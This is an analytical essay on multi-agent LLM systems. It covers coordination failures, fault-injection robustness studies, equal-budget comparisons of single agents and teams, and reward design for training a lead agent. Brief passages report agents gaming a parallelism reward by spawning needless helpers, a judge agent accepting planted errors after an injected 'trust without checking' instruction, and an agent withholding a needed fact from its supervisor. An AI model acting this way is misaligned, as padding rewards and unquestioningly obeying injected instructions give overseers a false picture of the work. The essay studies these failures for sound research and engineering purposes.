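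The figure for withheld information is probably too low. In one trace, an agent that handled a phone app knew the required login name format. It didn't tell the supervisor, the supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. An annotator can spot that case because the logins failed, but may never notice that another agent had a missing fact if its absence only makes the final answer worse. In HiddenBench, where the researchers know which facts each agent has, groups often fail to pool them.

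The models are also old. GPT-4o produced about 44% of the traces, and the rest come from models such as GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the small CodeLlama-7B, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents fail in late 2026. Failure counts in the data vary widely by model. Across 200 programming traces each, teams running CodeLlama-7B had 418 misalignment failures and teams running the larger and newer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had 66.

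Cemri and colleagues nevertheless expect that better models will not be enough. They changed ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, while keeping the same model. ChatDev originally solved 25.0% of 32 programming tasks. It solved 34.4% when only senior agents could end a discussion, and 40.6% when the agents repeated the work until the one playing the chief technology officer was satisfied. These gains are three and five extra programs, which is weak evidence, and the better of the two changes added only 1.9 points on a standard programming test.

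### Which failures do the most damage

A count of failures doesn't show how much harm each kind does. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, measured this by inserting 15 kinds of fault into three systems that ran on GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3. Their robustness score is the share of previously solved tasks that a system still solves with the fault present. The systems were:

- MetaGPT, a line of agents that write software in sequence and read from a common pool of messages
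- Table-Critic, in which a judge agent checks answers to questions about tables and sends wrong ones back
- Camel, in which two agents talk their way through an online purchase

Faults in message delivery did the least damage. Jia and colleagues duplicated messages, sent them back to their senders, or sent them to agents that had no use for them, and MetaGPT still solved more than 93% of the tasks it had solved before. Its ordinary software discards duplicates and lets each agent read only the messages relevant to its role. The other two systems have no message-handling component, so this result comes from MetaGPT alone.

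Contradictory or vague instructions did far more harm. MetaGPT kept at most 13.7% of its successes, and Table-Critic kept between 16.7% and 40.5%. Part of this drop comes from the test's design. In one example, the agents had to write a function that takes 10% off orders above $100 but never takes off more than $5. No function can satisfy both rules, and an agent that notices the conflict gets no credit.

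Jia and colleagues also told Table-Critic's judge to trust the other agent without checking, then inserted errors into that agent's reasoning. With GPT-5, Table-Critic kept only 6.3% of its successes because the judge followed that instruction. With the weaker DeepSeek-V3, it kept 70.6% because the judge often ignored the instruction and challenged the errors. Better instruction-following made this system more fragile, but the stronger model helped when false facts entered MetaGPT's messages. MetaGPT kept 45.3% of its successes with GPT-5 and 23.3% with DeepSeek-V3, because GPT-5 more often compared the messages with the original task.

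Giving information a second route between agents can help more than using a better model. Zhou and colleagues disturbed the messages between agents in three arrangements: a chain, a supervisor with one worker, and a chain with an extra direct link from the worker to the agent that makes the final decision. With these faults, the arrangement with the extra link solved 53.0% of tasks, while the other two solved about 3%. On a matched set of runs, adding the link fixed 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, while changing the model fixed 0.2% to 4.5%.

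The experiment's design favours this result, because the link carried a copy of the worker's findings from before the fault. When the fault struck earlier, the link made a difference of less than one point. Zhou and colleagues also tried resending lost requests and checking whether each message contained the evidence the task needed. Together, these measures brought success to 100% in the conditions tested, but they stopped working when the same fault affected every route the evidence could take.

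Some teams with a lead cope better. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (ICML 2025) covers agents that make mistakes rather than messages that get lost. A team in which one agent directed two others that talked to each other lost 5.5% of its performance, while the other two structures lost 10.5% and 23.7%. This team probably coped better than the one in Zhou and colleagues' test because its two helpers could correct each other, whereas Zhou's supervisor depended on a single worker.

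### One agent against a team on the same budget

Even a team whose communication works has to justify its cost. In many published comparisons the team also uses more tokens, so a better score may come from the extra computing and not from the teamwork. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave one agent and four kinds of team the same tools, the same prompts and the same budget for reasoning, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. The teams were:

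- Independent: agents work alone, and software joins their answers together without comparing them.
- Peers: agents debate with one another over several rounds.
- Lead and helpers: a lead assigns the work and checks what comes back.
- Hybrid: a lead directs the helpers, which can also message each other.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on six benchmarks. One model was unavailable for two of them, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. These are the averages:

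| | One agent | Independent | Peers | Lead and helpers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Error amplification in traces | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The three teams whose agents communicated did about as well as one agent, but took between three and a half and six times as many turns. If each system spread its 4,800 reasoning tokens evenly, one agent would have about 670 tokens to think with at each turn and a hybrid team about 110. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the averages, in which a team of n agents needs

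turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

This predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. It is based on only a few averages, so the larger numbers are extrapolations.

The equal budget seems to cover only the reasoning. Kim and colleagues also report that the hybrid teams had a fifth as many successes per token as a single agent. Since both solved nearly the same share of tasks, the hybrid teams must have used about five times as many tokens in total.

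The error amplification figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. A value of 17.2 can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because one agent already failed 53.4% of the tasks. By the averages in the table, independent agents failed 63.0% of the tasks, about 1.18 times as often as one agent, and teams with a lead failed about 1.01 times as often. Kim and colleagues put this task-level ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Having a lead check the work seems to limit the spread of errors, but the effect on final answers is far smaller than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests.

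### Tasks that suit a team

The overall averages hide large differences between tasks. The table shows changes relative to a single agent's score, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% appears as +80.8%.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (lead and helpers) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (peers) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (peers) | −11% |
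| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (lead and helpers) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. When a team evaluates a merger, one agent can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can study the effect on operations. None of them needs the others' results until the end. A single agent works through the same material in sequence and tends to cover each part too thinly.

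In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. One agent makes a wall from diorite, a type of stone, in three turns: it looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A team with a lead assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can see the inventory. Messages about those jobs used up the budget.

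Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to make things worse once one agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This is plausible, since a strong agent leaves a team less to improve. But peer teams did slightly better than one agent on the office tasks, where one agent solved 62.9%, and teams with a lead did much worse than one agent on the command-line tasks, where it solved 34.4%. The term for the rule in their statistical model was also no longer significant once they allowed for results from the same benchmark being alike. Whether a job splits into independent parts looks like a better guide.

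These results all come from small token budgets. An agent that repairs software in practice may use hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a team is more likely to help when the work doesn't fit in one agent's context window. Two of the benchmarks also used only 20 tasks per combination.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela compared one agent with five kinds of team, including a chain of workers, a debate, and a group whose best answer a judge picked. They held only the thinking tokens equal. The models answered questions from memory, without tools, and each question required linking several facts, such as finding a person's birthplace and then the river that runs through it. One agent was the best, or statistically tied with the best, at every thinking-token budget except the smallest.

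At that smallest budget, 100 tokens, one agent averaged 29.0% and the debating team 37.0%. At 500 tokens, the averages were 39.0% and 38.0%. Much of the teams' advantage at small budgets came from the Gemini models, where the budgets were not equal in practice. Gemini's software doesn't strictly enforce the budget, and a team that calls the model several times gets more visible reasoning under the same nominal budget than one agent calling it once. Questions answered from memory also leave a team little work to divide, so these results don't carry over to web research.

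### When spending more pays off

Anthropic's research system is the best-known case of a team doing much better than one agent. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), it beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's own test of research questions. It used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, so its score per token was about half the single agent's.

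The extra tokens can still be worthwhile. A single agent may not be able to use 3.75 times as many tokens well, because its context window fills up and its accuracy falls. The helpers also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%, which an equal-token comparison doesn't measure. A customer who needs a report in ten minutes may be willing to pay for the extra tokens. It would help to know how well the single agent does with more tokens, for example when it answers several times and keeps the best answer.

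Anthropic came closer to a fair comparison in August 2026, when it used agents to search 15 open-source software projects for security holes. In the ordinary method, each agent searches a part of the code that it is assigned and works alone. In the other, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a machine each and a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were new and valid. The results for Claude Mythos Preview were:

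| | Separate agents | Cooperating agents |
|---|---|---|
| Security holes found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Holes per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 |

By these numbers, the cooperating agents were three times as efficient. But the separate agents had been told to search the core code, and about half of the cooperating agents' finds were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judges the two methods to be about equal per token. The team's advantage may therefore come from its freedom to search where holes were easy to find. Giving separate agents the same freedom would show whether it does.

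The cooperating agents did do some things that separate agents could not. They built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of security hole, and kept finding new holes at a steady rate. The two methods found only 12 holes in common, so a company that wants to find as many as possible has reason to use both. Searching for holes suits a team particularly well because one agent's miss doesn't spoil another's work. The Fermat proofs had some of the same advantage.

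### Removing helpers that add nothing

Many companies have more helper agents than they need, according to Anthropic's *Building agents* (Diane Sarkis, 22 October 2026). A company often wants one assistant for all its products, but a different team of employees owns each product and builds its own agent, so the system ends up matching the company's organisation chart. Anthropic had earlier named separate ownership as a reason to use several agents, so its emphasis has changed.

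Sarkis describes a customer-facing assistant whose specialist helpers, about a dozen of them, slowed it down and made it hard to keep a consistent tone. Other designs use one agent to classify the request, pass it through a fixed series of reasoning steps, and put a coordinator in charge. In many of these cases, one clear set of instructions, four or five simple tools for fetching data, and strict checks on the output would handle most of the task.

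The recommended replacement is one agent with skills, which are sets of instructions that the agent loads into its context window only when it needs them. It would load the refund rules, for example, only when a customer asks for a refund. This gives much of the benefit of a separate refunds agent without a handoff. In Anthropic's comparisons across several companies, a single agent with skills frequently gave better quality than a team of helpers or a single agent with all its instructions in one prompt, often at lower cost. Sarkis gives no figures for this, and the companies chose Anthropic's help, so they may not be typical.

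Helpers still make sense, in Anthropic's view, when:

- one agent measurably gets worse as its context window fills
- several tasks can run at once, each in a fresh window that nobody needs afterwards
- one agent struggles to choose among its tools, or its instructions conflict
- a separate agent should check the work, or should have different permissions

Cognition ended up with a similar design, in which one agent writes and others advise. A developer who follows the list would keep the helpers for financial analysis and remove them for crafting the wall.

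### Training models to work together

Most of these results come from models that were trained to work alone and then given instructions for working in a team. Epoch AI argues that models will learn in training how many helpers to start, how to split the work and how to handle conflicts, and that developers will stop writing this into prompts. It compares this to how early users of GPT-4 improved its answers by adding "let's think step by step" to their prompts, until later models learned to do so in training.

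Moonshot AI has already done some of this with its model Kimi K2.5. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces (2026)* describes the training, in which a lead agent learned to direct up to 100 helpers over as many as 1,500 steps. The lead's reward had three parts:

r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

r_perf rewards a good final result, r_parallel rewards giving out work to run at the same time, and r_finish rewards helpers that complete their parts. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ changed during training. Moonshot presumably added the extra rewards because a lead rewarded only for the result might never try using helpers. A lead could also collect the extra rewards by starting helpers needlessly, so Moonshot used a measure that separates real parallel progress from padding. At first only the lead was trained, with the helpers fixed, and later both were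 trained together. Moonshot has not published the full method, so other researchers can't easily repeat it.

Chen and colleagues and Park and colleagues trained agents to pool facts, with modest gains. Anthropic's tests of pooling facts and building a game showed that newer models are also better teammates, whatever the cause. But Anthropic concludes from the same experiments that neither intelligence nor good behavior by each agent on its own guarantees cooperation. In one experiment, agents had to share a system with limited capacity for running jobs. Each agent decided to request a slot about 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Training many copies of one model to cooperate may not stop them from all making the same mistake at once.

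Some of a team's overhead would also remain after any amount of training. People hold meetings because explaining a task usually takes less effort than doing it. But Anthropic points out that for agents, passing on context takes about as much compute as acting on it, because the receiving model has to process every token. Training can teach agents to send fewer and better messages, but the receiver still has to read them.

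Better training also improves the single agent that a team has to beat. In Kim and colleagues' results, stronger models did better in every arrangement, with no clear sign that teams gained more than single agents. Training for teamwork will therefore close the gap only if it improves teams faster than general progress improves single agents. That seems most likely for work that splits into independent parts or is too large for one context window, where teams already do well. Training would help much less on the Minecraft wall, because even perfectly trained helpers would have nothing useful to do.
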